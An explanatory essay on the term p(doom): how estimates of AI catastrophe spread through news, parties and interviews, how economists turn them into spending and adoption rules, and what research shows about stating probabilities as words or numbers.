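On 3 May, The Independent ran one of the early headlines, "ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'". The article was about Paul Christiano, who had published separate figures for takeover, mass death and a ruined future six days earlier. The headline used one rounded number without specifying what it covered.

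In mid-July, two outlets explained the term to the general public within days of each other. Fast Company told readers how to calculate their own score, and Australia's ABC News called p(doom) a dark in-joke that might also be one of the most important questions facing humanity. That week Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI scientist, gave a p(doom) of about 20%. His answer was unusually informative because he included some of the estimates behind it, so readers could see where they disagreed with him. He saw a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a more than 50% chance that AI systems or people would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. These multiply to more than 25%, so something else in his reasoning must have lowered the total.

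Kevin Roose's article "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric" appeared in the New York Times on 6 December 2023. Roose, a technology columnist, traced the term to Tyler's 2009 comment, described how it had gone from forum shorthand to common use in the AI industry, and discussed how vague it was. Journalists have since given their own estimates. Roose's p(doom) is 5–15%, and his podcast co-host Casey Newton gives 5%.

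Some rationalists were already tired of the term. On 1 January 2024, less than four weeks after Roose's article, Isaac King published a LessWrong post called "Stop talking about p(doom)". The request had little effect outside the forum. The Spectator and the New Yorker ran pieces on the subject that March, and later in the year the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its new record label p(doom) Records. By then, people were asking for the number at parties and on podcasts.

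### September 2026

p(doom) reached its largest audience through the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, and he accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios reported later that week that the post had over 110 million views.

Evan Hubinger then publicly backed Coxon. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at over 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. His statement was much more controversial because he still held a senior post at Anthropic, while Coxon was leaving.

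Many people took it as either a terrible public relations mistake or an attempt at marketing through fear, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Tyler had made a similar accusation in 2010 against what was then a small charity. Marketing isn't a very convincing explanation for what Hubinger wrote, because telling investors that your company doesn't know how to control its future product is unlikely to help sell shares, and Coxon was giving up his job. Tyler's point about selection is harder to dismiss, because people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to go into alignment research.

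Reporters now had to explain the term to people who had never heard of it. Scribner, writing for Axios on 9 September, defined it in a sentence. He also said that there was no scientific way to work out the odds, and that experts generally agree today's chatbots aren't plotting to end the world.

His article also shows how easily the numbers get mixed up. It opens by describing a "non-zero chance" that AI kills off humanity within a decade, a much weaker claim than Hubinger's, since a one-in-a-million chance is also non-zero. Further down, a chart gives experts' estimates of catastrophic harm from AI between 2025 and 2030, with dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% and false information at 12.8%. These are estimates of catastrophic harm within about five years, not of human extinction, though they look like the p(doom) figures elsewhere in the article.

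### What 10% sounds like outside a lab

According to Axios, AI researchers speak a "probabilistic dialect" that sounds foreign to most people. Inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but almost nobody would accept a 10% risk of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't yet know how to make it safe.

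This does change how people hear the number, but the uncertainty doesn't make the risk any smaller. Suppose a researcher thinks the chance of extinction is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. Her credence is 10%, and the expected number of deaths is the same as if she were sure the chance was 10%. Her uncertainty does mean that new evidence could move her estimate a long way, which is a good reason to look for that evidence before building the system, but not a reason for the public to relax. The Boeing comparison may even be too mild, since passengers can choose not to fly, while the public can't opt out of the risk from AI.

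Hubinger's "really do earnestly believe" also suggests that he wanted to raise an alarm, and politicians certainly heard it. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, invited other senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers" the following week. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that same Wednesday, described the danger in words. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to permanently lose control of it, and then "most people could die".

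Others responded with numbers of their own. On 9 September the founder of the website 15.ai, who goes by "15", posted a p(doom) of under 1% and said it hadn't changed much. A day later he defined it as the probability that AI will have made humans extinct by 2100, allowing for people's efforts to prevent it. In late October the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put his p(doom) at 5% to 50%, depending on what counts as doom.

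## Where people are asked for their number

The founder of 15.ai and Scott Aaronson volunteered their estimates, but people usually give one because somebody asks. How precise the answer must be depends on who is asking. At a dinner party, "I don't know" is enough, but an economist filling in a formula needs a figure and may have to make one up.

### At parties

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, holds dinner parties in West Berkeley for people who worry about AI and people who are curious about them. At gatherings like hers, someone may open a conversation with "What are your timelines?" or "What's your p(doom)?" A visiting journalist took the second question to mean the chance that AI kills everyone if it becomes smarter than people. On that reading, a guest who doubts that such AI will ever exist could still give a high number.

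At a dinner in November 2023, Paul Crowley, a cryptographer working on Android, put his p(doom) at "well above eighty per cent". The other guests, including Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, were wary of giving a number and deferred to Katja Grace. She said she was deeply confused about the question, as she thought nearly every honest person was, and could only narrow her answer to "between ten and ninety per cent".

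Grace drew a conclusion even from a range that wide. She said that a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptably high if you take it seriously, and her whole range is at 10% or above. A more exact estimate would not have changed that conclusion, but it would matter for choosing what to do. A desperate measure that carried a 20% risk of catastrophe itself might make sense if the chance of extinction were 90%, but not if it were 10%.

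Nobody at a party writes the answers down or checks them later, but Grace collects answers more formally in her day job. She helped found AI Impacts in 2014 because everyone she knew seemed worried and she wanted to understand better whether they should be. The group later surveyed AI researchers about the danger, and economists now cite the results.

### In interviews

The internet show Doom Debates has a segment called "What's Your P(Doom)", written with a joke trademark sign. The host, Liron Shapira, thinks AI may well kill everyone. In *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*, he tells Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, that he is about to ask "the number one question". Vardi guesses the question before Shapira can ask it.

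Vardi answered that p(doom) isn't well defined, because there are many possible dooms and because people can still change course. He preferred to ask whether humanity will be here in a thousand years. He thought it won't be on the present course, because an economy can't grow at 2.1% a year for that long on a finite planet. Shapira narrowed the question to the chance that nearly everyone is dead by 2050, with no descendants. Vardi said he didn't expect extinction by then and began talking about jobs. Shapira asked for a rough number, and later for a ballpark range. Vardi declined to give a number but said it was very, very unlikely.

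Shapira asked Vardi, "Less than one percent?" Vardi agreed, thirteen minutes after the question of a number first came up, and added that such numbers come "out of thin air".

A list of p(doom) values could now include Vardi at under 1%, but Shapira suggested that figure and Vardi agreed to it. Vardi would presumably also have agreed to "Less than five percent?", since anything under 1% is also under 5%. The figure also leaves out most of what worries him. He says that we aren't doomed but "we are screwed", because he thinks automation will probably take office workers' jobs and sense of purpose, and make politics angrier. He also signed the 2023 public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which readers might not expect of someone listed at under 1%.

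Shapira calls the answer a baseline, then takes his guest through a series of arguments, the "Doom Train", to find out where the guest stops agreeing.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (finding out what happens inside neural networks) at Google DeepMind, refuses to give his p(doom) or his timelines in public. He told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the questions are "ridiculously complicated", involving geopolitics and economics as well as machine learning. He also said that people anchor on a prominent researcher's number without asking whether being good at interpretability qualifies someone to forecast when advanced AI will arrive.

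His main reason was that he doesn't think the number affects what people should do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any thinking task a person can, might arrive very soon, in ten to twenty years, or much later. Alignment might be easy or need completely new methods. He knows of no argument good enough to rule out any of these, so he wants the field to have plans for all of them. Different probabilities would change how he divided the effort, but "probably not that much".

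This is a reasonable position for someone choosing research projects, since a field with many researchers can pursue several at once. It works less well for decisions that allow only one choice. Nanda himself advises against steps that would ruin the safety community's credibility if AGI took more than five years. Whether such a step is worth the risk depends on how likely AGI is within five years, so someone who thinks the chance is 95% should weigh it differently from someone who thinks it is 5%.

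Rohin Shah gave an interviewer an optimistic estimate of 90%, which he later had to explain. A reader of *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* objected that the number couldn't apply to every kind of AI risk, because that would leave almost no chance of a bad outcome short of extinction. Shah replied that a note early in the transcript had restricted nearly everything he said to "adversarial optimization against humans", meaning AI systems that work against people. He also said he wouldn't take the number too seriously, since he might have given a different one at another time of day.

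### In job interviews

There is little public evidence that employers ask job candidates for their p(doom), even at companies whose leaders publicly state their own. The best-documented interview question about AI risk doesn't involve a probability.

Every candidate at Anthropic has a "culture interview" with an employee nominated by colleagues. According to Axios' *Scoop* (August 2026), one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Interviewers have suggested questions but no fixed script, which may be why other applicants remember a milder question about safety and revenue. Two former employees said the stock question was new, and posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace discussion site, suggest that interviewers were using it in 2025. One poster wrote that they had honestly said they wouldn't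 be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer".

The question tests how much a candidate would give up for safety, not how likely they think a catastrophe is. Candidates with a p(doom) of 1% and 50% could both say they would accept the loss, and the one at 50% might still hate to lose the money. If Anthropic asked for a number, it would soon learn very little from the answers, because some applicants to the top AI companies already pay thousands of dollars for coaching, and a coach could easily tell them which figure to give.

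People also sort themselves before any interview. In the comments on a LessWrong post, *irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees*, an OpenAI employee wrote that many people who take extinction seriously refuse to join the company. Others join, become stressed or feel sidelined, and leave. He could think of only one person whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on such beliefs, and he called the circumstances complicated. If he is right, the average p(doom) inside a company can fall over time without anyone asking for the number. Another commenter thought this understated the company's responsibility, since making worried people feel sidelined in effect selects against them.

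### Turning the number into a budget

A phrase like Bernie Sanders's "extraordinary dangers" doesn't help anyone draw up a budget. Governments have a routine method for weighing small probabilities of death. American agencies that write safety rules value an average life at about $10 million, which lets them compare the cost of a rule with the deaths it should prevent. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has applied the same method to AI.

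*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts with a 1% chance that everyone dies. At $10 million a life, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger is ten to twenty years away, people can spread the cost, and spending 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate.

He then has to allow for how well the money works. In his main case, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. With ten years to prepare, the best amount to spend depends on the starting risk as follows:

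| Chance of extinction with no spending | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | nothing |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |

Spending should be zero when even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones's approximate rule puts that threshold at a risk of about a third of 1%. LeCun's estimate of under 0.01% is far below it, while Hubinger's 10% within a decade is at least ten times the 1% in Jones's main case. The two men should therefore recommend very different budgets. These results don't count people who haven't been born yet. Counting even one future generation the size of today's population raises the 15.8% to 29.5%.

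Jones chose the 1% figure himself, and he calls his range of 0–2% relatively conservative. He cites a survey by Grace and others of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5% or 10% depending on the question, but he uses it only as evidence that the risk is worth taking seriously. He also compares the risk with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3% and led the United States to give up nearly 4% of GDP through reduced activity. When he varies the starting risk evenly between 0% and 2%, along with the other uncertain inputs, the average recommendation is 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations the best amount is zero.

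An EA Forum post titled *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, so more than a thousandfold) treated Jones's result as a case for more funding. A commenter who hadn't read Jones's paper asked how much risk each dollar removes. Jones had to assume an answer, and his result depends on it. If spending were a fifth as effective as in his main case, the best amount to spend would be zero even at a 1% risk. The commenter also pointed out that many people working on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse, and feared that spending $100 billion a year might do more harm than good. Jones's equations exclude that possibility because in them more spending always lowers the risk.

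### Turning it into a yes or no

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers whether to use the technology at all. He imagines an AI that raises living standards by 10% a year but has a fixed chance each year of killing everyone, and works out how many years people should run it.

One more year brings 10% more consumption. The expected loss is the yearly chance of extinction multiplied by the value of a year of life. Jones puts that value at six years' consumption for an average American. He gets this figure because government agencies value a life at $10 million, or about $250,000 for each remaining year of a 40-year-old's life, and average consumption is about $40,000.

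- If the risk is 1% a year, the cost is 1% × 6 = 6%, which is less than 10%, so people should carry on. A year of life is worth more to richer people, so the cost rises as they prosper. It reaches 10% after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times higher. By then there has been a one in three chance of extinction.
- If the risk is 2% a year, the cost is 2% × 6 = 12%, and people should switch the AI off immediately.

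The recommendation is 40 years at a 1% annual risk and none at 2%, and it reaches none at about 1.7%. Jones writes that the two risk figures are "completely made up" and chose them to show how the trade-off works. The recommendation therefore depends heavily on a difference in risk that nobody can measure.

The 40-year figure also depends on how people value extra wealth, which economists describe with a number for risk aversion. At 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, so there is a limit to how much wealth can improve life. With risk aversion of 2 and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, Jones would stop the AI after four and a half years, for a cumulative extinction risk of 4%.

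In a second model, people face the risk only once, when they first adopt the AI, which makes it easier to compare with a p(doom). Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting for an AI that only raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, and for one that also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth only | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth and longer lives |
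|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference because they don't lose their value as people get richer, and because they can be weighed directly against the chance of dying. Someone with risk aversion of 2 who shares Hinton's 10–20% estimate should refuse an AI that only makes people rich, but accept one that also doubles their lifespan. Grace's 10–90% range would be precise enough for the first decision, since all of it is above the 4.9% cutoff, but not for the second, since the 29% cutoff falls inside it.

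Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people, because the risk to each individual is the same. He notes that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower all the limits in the table.

He also leaves out the option of waiting, though he says it may be best to delay until safety work has reduced the risk as far as it can, and then do the calculation. An EA Forum post that borrows his title, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends the model to cover pauses. Its writer added a correction in August 2025 because the code had stopped at local optima. With the corrected code, some pause is best for certain input values. As with the budget, an economist has to choose a probability before recommending a delay.

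### Where the economists' figures come from

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner take their figures from the public lists of p(doom). Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, split the number into four conditional probabilities:

- p₁: transformative AI arrives.
- p₂: it takes over the important decisions, which in their usage includes people handing them over willingly.
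- p₃: its goals conflict with human flourishing.
- p₄: its goals are good at first, but nobody can correct them when they later go wrong.

Doom can happen in two ways, with bad goals from the start or good goals that go bad:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four are 50%, the first part is 12.5% and the second 6.25%, which makes about 19%. Growiec and Prettner then choose values that roughly reproduce the estimates of well-known people. Some of their rows:

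| Person | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Result | Published figure they aimed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 95% | 100% | 100% | – | 95% | over 95% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 70% | 90% | 40% | 60% | 48% | 50% |
| Yoshua Bengio | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Dario Amodei | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 10–25% |
| Yann LeCun | 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The published figures come from PauseAI's list, so an answer given to an interviewer can end up as a target in an economics paper, and some of its ambiguity carries over. The 50% used for Hinton is close to his independent impression, but he usually gives 10–20%, which would have needed a different row. The four components are the economists' own guesses, and they warn readers not to attribute them to the people named. As far as they know, nobody has asked experts for these components. Bengio came close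 to giving them in July 2023, when he partly broke down his own 20%.

The Bengio and Amodei rows both total about 20%, but in Bengio's the AI may never be built, while in Amodei's it certainly will be and people will probably keep control of it. The two rows support different policies, and a reader who saw only the totals couldn't tell them apart.

The formula also treats doom as certain once an AI with bad goals has taken over. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that economic work of this kind assumes a misaligned superintelligence will harm people. To allow for doubt, the formula would need a fifth factor, the probability that such an AI does fatal harm. If that probability were 50%, Bengio's 19% would become 9%.

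In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would accept a 0.28% risk in return for 30% growth a year if risk aversion is 1.5, which they consider realistic. If risk aversion is 1, the planner would accept a 45% risk. Only LeCun's p(doom) in the table is below 0.28%, so on Growiec and Prettner's preferred assumptions nearly everyone listed should oppose building the technology.

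That limit is much stricter than Jones's, largely because of the value they put on life. They measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive, and their published results match a calculation that sets consumption today at about 47,000 times that minimum. This looks like annual consumption in dollars, with a survival minimum of one dollar a year. It makes a year of life worth more than 400 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Using Jones's six in the same formula, still with risk aversion of 1.5, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Ord's 10% falls between those two limits, so the choice of units decides whether someone who shares his estimate should accept the risk.

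They also calculate that, with risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of the world's consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They compare this with the roughly $50 million the world spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020 and call the underinvestment "colossal".

They argue that even LeCun's estimate would justify paying at least 10% of consumption a year, but their calculation uses a risk of about 2%, which is 200 times the p(doom) of 0.01% they list for him in their own table. The 2% combines a 1% chance of bad goals and a 1% chance of goals that can't be corrected, and it assumes that AI takes over. LeCun's unconditional figure is much lower because he thinks a takeover is very unlikely.

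## The case for stating numbers

People who favour stating credences as percentages argue that words often hide differences between people's estimates. A percentage, they say, shows when two people disagree, lets others check it against the speaker's other beliefs, and makes a change of mind obvious. For example, LeCun's p(doom) of 0.01% is far below the 2% risk that Growiec and Prettner used in their calculation. If LeCun had only said that he wasn't worried, and the economists had only assumed "a small risk", the difference would have been easy to miss.

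### Two optimists

AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?*, a short entry on a website that answers questions about AI risk, gives the example of two people who both say "I'm optimistic". One means that p(doom) is below 1%, and the other that it is below 20%. They could talk at length without noticing that one's upper limit is twenty times the other's.

Lina Khan was asked for her p(doom) while she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and she said she was an optimist. When the interviewer checked whether that meant zero, she replied, "no, no, more like 15%". In Jones's model, a country facing a risk of only 2% should spend nearly a quarter of its GDP on reducing it.

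American intelligence officers had the same trouble with words in 1951. That March, a National Intelligence Estimate warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellites was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced it, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

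A vague phrase did more damage ten years later, before the Bay of Pigs invasion, when Cuban exiles tried to overthrow Fidel Castro. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the American military chiefs agreed among themselves that the plan had about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy read it as favourable and approved the invasion.

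Kent wanted intelligence officers to use a few phrases with fixed meanings:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

The scale has no phrase for anything between 12% and 20%, which is where Khan's 15% and most of Hinton's 10–20% fall. Kent had noticed a related problem with 30%. A 30% chance that something important is true matters a great deal, but a reader who sees "improbable" will probably take it much more negatively than the writer intended.

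Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought a writer could only convey a general impression, and pointed out that many readers were poets too. Kent admitted this was true but wrote, "I am not reconciled; I deplore it". He never got his chart printed in the back of the estimates. A companion survey, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" meant and much disagreement about most other expressions.

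### What readers take from words and numbers

Many organisations now have a glossary like Kent's. NATO's defines "likely" as 60–90% and "unlikely" as 10–40%. A 2021 study tested whether people who had just read that glossary understood its terms.

They used answers from 1,202 English-speaking adults in Canada and the United States. Participants read the NATO scale and then an invented intelligence report about 1,000 displaced civilians, which said that it was likely (or unlikely) that half of them would survive (or die). Some people saw only the word, some saw the word with its range, and some saw only the range. Everyone then gave their best estimate of the probability the analyst had in mind. These are the results for the 902 people whose copy of the glossary included the numbers:

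| What the report gave | Best estimate fell inside NATO's range | Answered 50%, or within a point of it |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 40% | 37% |
| Word and range | 69% | 9% |
| Range only | 69% | 6% |

Among people who saw only a word, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%. Some of those who answered 50% may have meant "I don't know". When the researchers removed them, the estimates for the two words did differ, but people who had seen numbers still agreed with the scale more often. Adding the word to the numerical range didn't help, so the improvement came from the numbers. About three in ten people still gave a best estimate outside a range that was on their screen, so numbers reduce misunderstanding but don't eliminate it.

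The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues had already found a similar result using sentences from real reports by the UN climate panel. Readers understood "very likely" better when its numerical range appeared beside it, and the team repeated the finding in 24 countries and 17 languages.

Numbers also seem to stay accurate when people pass them on. Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) studied how uncertainty changes as people retell a message, using official documents on politics, the environment, public health and the economy, and concluded that numbers are more likely than words to be passed on accurately. The history of p(doom) suggests a limit to this, because people can repeat a number exactly and still leave out the details that give it meaning. Shendruk's restatement of Hubinger's forecast kept the 10% but not the deadline.

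Probability words can also carry advice. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found in experiments that verbal probabilities conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, while numbers did the opposite. "It's unlikely that AI will kill us" sounds like a reason to relax, and "there's a 10% chance that AI will kill us" doesn't, though the same person could honestly say both. A speaker who wants to report a belief without giving advice is better off using a number.

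It is less clear whether better understanding leads to better decisions. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) point out in *Words or Numbers?* that researchers have established that readers misinterpret phrases such as "likely", but know much less about how this affects what readers do.

### People with a reason to persuade

The people in these experiments were trying to understand an honest message. Tim Tyler complained in 2010 that organisations with something to gain were choosing the message. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) tested how people choose between words and numbers when they have something to gain, in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*.

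In the first experiment, 500 senders knew the chance of drawing a red ball from a box, and 500 receivers had to guess it from a message. Half of the senders wrote one message with a number and picked another from a menu of phrases such as "it is probable", then said which they would rather send. When these senders earned more if the receiver guessed accurately, 14% preferred words. When they earned more for a high guess, or for a low one, that share rose by 25 percentage points. In the second experiment, academics described the size of an effect from a research paper to government policymakers, and rewarding them for exaggeration raised the use of words by 29 percentage points from a base of 13%.

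Most senders wouldn't lie with a number. Even when they could profit by misleading, 76% of the numbers in the first experiment were no more than three points off in the profitable direction. Words gave senders more room to mislead, because someone who knows that the chance is 57% can say "probable" and tell themselves it's true. The words did mislead receivers. Those whose sender gained from a high guess guessed 22.7 points higher than those whose sender gained from a low one, and they didn't correct enough for the incentive even when they knew about it.

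On this evidence, somebody who wants to alarm or reassure the public about AI will find it easier to do so with "a real danger" or "a manageable risk" than with a percentage. But stating a number protects less against misleading claims about p(doom) than about coloured balls, because the senders in the experiment knew the correct answer, so a wrong number was a lie. Nobody knows the correct chance of extinction, and a speaker's own credence may be as wide as Katja Grace's 10–90%. She could pick either end of that range to suit her audience without saying anything she knew to be false. Thaler and colleagues found something similar among the other half of the first experiment's senders, who chose between an exact number and a range ten points wide. A reason to persuade made them 30 percentage points more likely to choose the range.

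### What rounding costs

The studies so far examine whether a number gets a forecaster's meaning across to readers. They don't test whether its extra precision is informative, and a forecaster who says 23% may know no more than one who says "unlikely". Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts from a tournament sponsored by the American intelligence agencies. Between 2011 and 2015, the 1,832 volunteers in the study gave percentages for 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would set off a nuclear bomb by a given date.

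The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a wider band and compared the Brier scores before and after. Two bands correspond to phrases like "we judge", which tell the reader only that something is more likely than not. Three correspond to low, medium and high confidence, and seven to the intelligence agencies' official vocabulary. With two bands, a forecast of 2% becomes 25%, so if the event doesn't happen, its Brier score worsens from 0.0004 to 0.0625. The table gives the average worsening in each group's score:

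| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Untrained, working alone | Trained, working in teams | Superforecasters (top 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bands | 31.4% | 15.0% | 48.6% | 562% |
| 3 bands | 11.8% | 5.9% | 17.8% | 236% |
| 7 equal bands | 1.9% | 0.5% | 3.3% | 40.4% |
| 7 bands in the 2015 official vocabulary | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 6.1% |

Rounding hurt the best forecasters most, because it removed distinctions they could make. A few questions account for much of the superforecasters' very large average losses from rounding. Their median losses are lower, at 142% when forecasts are rounded to two bands and 1.7% when they are rounded to the official vocabulary.

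The bottom row weakens the case for replacing words with percentages. Rounding forecasts to the official vocabulary worsened the forecasters' Brier scores as a group by 0.7%, or about a thousandth of a point on an average of 0.153. However, the study only simulated the use of words, and nobody in the tournament had to write or interpret a phrase. If every reader knew the seven phrases by heart, most writers would lose almost nothing by using them. The NATO experiment gives reason to doubt that readers do, since a majority of its participants got the word wrong just after reading a glossary. Together the two studies make a better case for numbers than either does alone.

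The official vocabulary did better than seven equal bands because its end bands are narrow. "Remote" covers roughly 1–5%, whereas with equal bands it would cover everything up to 14%, including both LeCun's 0.01% and Ord's 10%. Even the official bands would put 0.1% and 1% together, yet Jones recommends spending nothing at 0.1% and 15.8% of GDP at 1%.

People may not be able to make distinctions that fine, however. Friedman told the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision brought especially large gains in accuracy on very rare events. This is true for superforecasters, whose scores were 86% worse on average when their lowest forecasts were rounded to 7%. The results for forecasters as a whole are mixed. Rounding the lowest forecasts worsened the average score by 3.4%, but it improved the median by 0.5%, and by 7.5% under a rule that punishes misplaced certainty more heavily. Many volunteers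 who said "almost zero" were therefore too confident. Someone who puts p(doom) at 0.01% may resemble a superforecaster or one of these volunteers, and nobody has a track record on this question that would show which.

### How far this carries over to extinction

Friedman and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their data. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, and no question ran for years. They found that precision improved accuracy at every time horizon they had, but all of those horizons fit within the tournament. Every question also had to be clear enough for a judge to record the answer, and most requests for a p(doom) are not that clear.

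In the study, education, numeracy and thinking style predicted almost nothing about who benefited from precision once the researchers had allowed for forecasting skill. Volunteers who answered more questions, worked in teams or took an hour's training in probability could make finer distinctions. Some of the apparent benefit of answering more questions is statistical, since a longer record makes small differences easier to detect. To the extent that practice does help, precision is harder to justify in forecasts of extinction, because forecasters can't practise on such events.

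The studies of readers apply much better here, because whether a reader understands that Hubinger means 10% and not 40% doesn't depend on whether 10% is correct or on when anyone will find out. So numbers probably help people say what they think about extinction, but there is little evidence that the second digit of such a number means anything.

Kent's work supports the case against vague words, but it is weak support for putting a percentage on the end of the world. When an analyst could not estimate the chances of something important, Kent wanted to call it "possible", with no adjective in front of the word. He complained that officials wouldn't accept this and, when told that an estimate was impossible, asked, "what are you paid for, anyway?" Shapira put Moshe Vardi in much the same position. Kent also dropped his first scale, which had eleven steps, because his evidence didn't justify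 such sharp distinctions.

The LessWrong post *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* argues that no single probability is correct for an unprecedented catastrophe. One commenter replied that people who know physics and geology well could work out what a giant projectile does to a planet without having seen it happen. The commenter thought everyday evidence about algorithms, economics and geopolitics was likewise enough for an ideal reasoner to settle the question of AI doom. If so, there is a right answer. But human experts are not ideal reasoners, and they have reached answers from 0.01% to 99.9% using much the same evidence.

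### Scott Alexander on events that happen once

That dispute stems from an older doubt about whether a single event can have a probability. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) cite John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among the sceptics, and mention the reply that every event is unique in some way, so whether it has precedents depends on how you describe it. Scott Alexander has defended such probabilities so often that he calls the repetition a blogger's curse. His Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* gives five arguments for them.

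Alexander's first argument is that percentages are convenient. Everyone agrees that an expert can sensibly say people probably won't land on Mars by 2050. She might add that it's "very unlikely", but so is reaching Pluto by 2050, and so is reaching the Andromeda galaxy, which would require overturning known physics. Instead of inventing more phrases to separate these cases, she could use percentages, which Alexander describes as a vocabulary of 100 words that people can easily compare. He adds that the extra detail is real, since events that superforecasters rate at 23% happen closer to 23% of the time than 20%. The rounding study supports a more modest claim, because by its cautious test the average superforecaster could reliably use about eleven bands, each roughly nine percentage points wide.

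Another of Alexander's arguments concerns Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters. Suppose they put the chance of Joe Biden's impeachment at 17%. Other good forecasters would independently reach a similar number. The team's estimate would rise and fall sensibly with the news, and an oil trader who relied on it would do better in the long run than one who used some other number. Alexander thinks a number that behaves like this is the chance of the event. If a critic insists that it can't be a probability, he is happy to call it a "shmrobability", as long as the critic treats it exactly like a probability. He gives a shmrobability of 20% that AI will destroy all humans before 2100.

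The 17% is credible because of Samotsvety's record and the agreement of other forecasters. The 20% has neither, and a policymaker who relied on it couldn't learn over many cases whether that had been wise. Alexander has shown that a one-time event can have a useful probability, but it doesn't follow that anyone has found one for extinction.

Alexander accepts that people hold their probabilities about AI more lightly than their probabilities about politics, but he thinks a percentage is still the best way to state a lightly held opinion. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and it is also 50% for a coin that you know is biased but not in which direction. The number describes the balance between the outcomes, not how much you know about them. Alexander says that anyone who wants to know how much thought went into a number can ask. That works in conversation, but most people see these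 figures in a news story or on a list, where they can't ask. Muehlhauser's guidance to Open Philanthropy's staff deals with this by having the author write down what supports each claim.

The most contested claim in Alexander's essay is that if you knew nothing at all about whether AI could destroy the world, your probability should be 50%. In *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, an episode of the podcast *Increments*, the hosts call this view "insane" and say that they aren't defending frequentism either. The 50% is a problem because it depends on how you divide up the future. If the options are "AI destroys the world" and "it doesn't", ignorance gives each 50%. If they are extinction, survival under AI control and survival with people in charge, the same ignorance gives extinction 33%. Alexander's case doesn't depend on the 50%, though. He brings it up to show that nobody is that ignorant.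 People know that the world has lasted a very long time, that most inventions don't destroy it, and that AI is a more plausible danger than a new way of cracking walnuts. He thinks anyone who weighs these facts will arrive at some probability and might as well state it.

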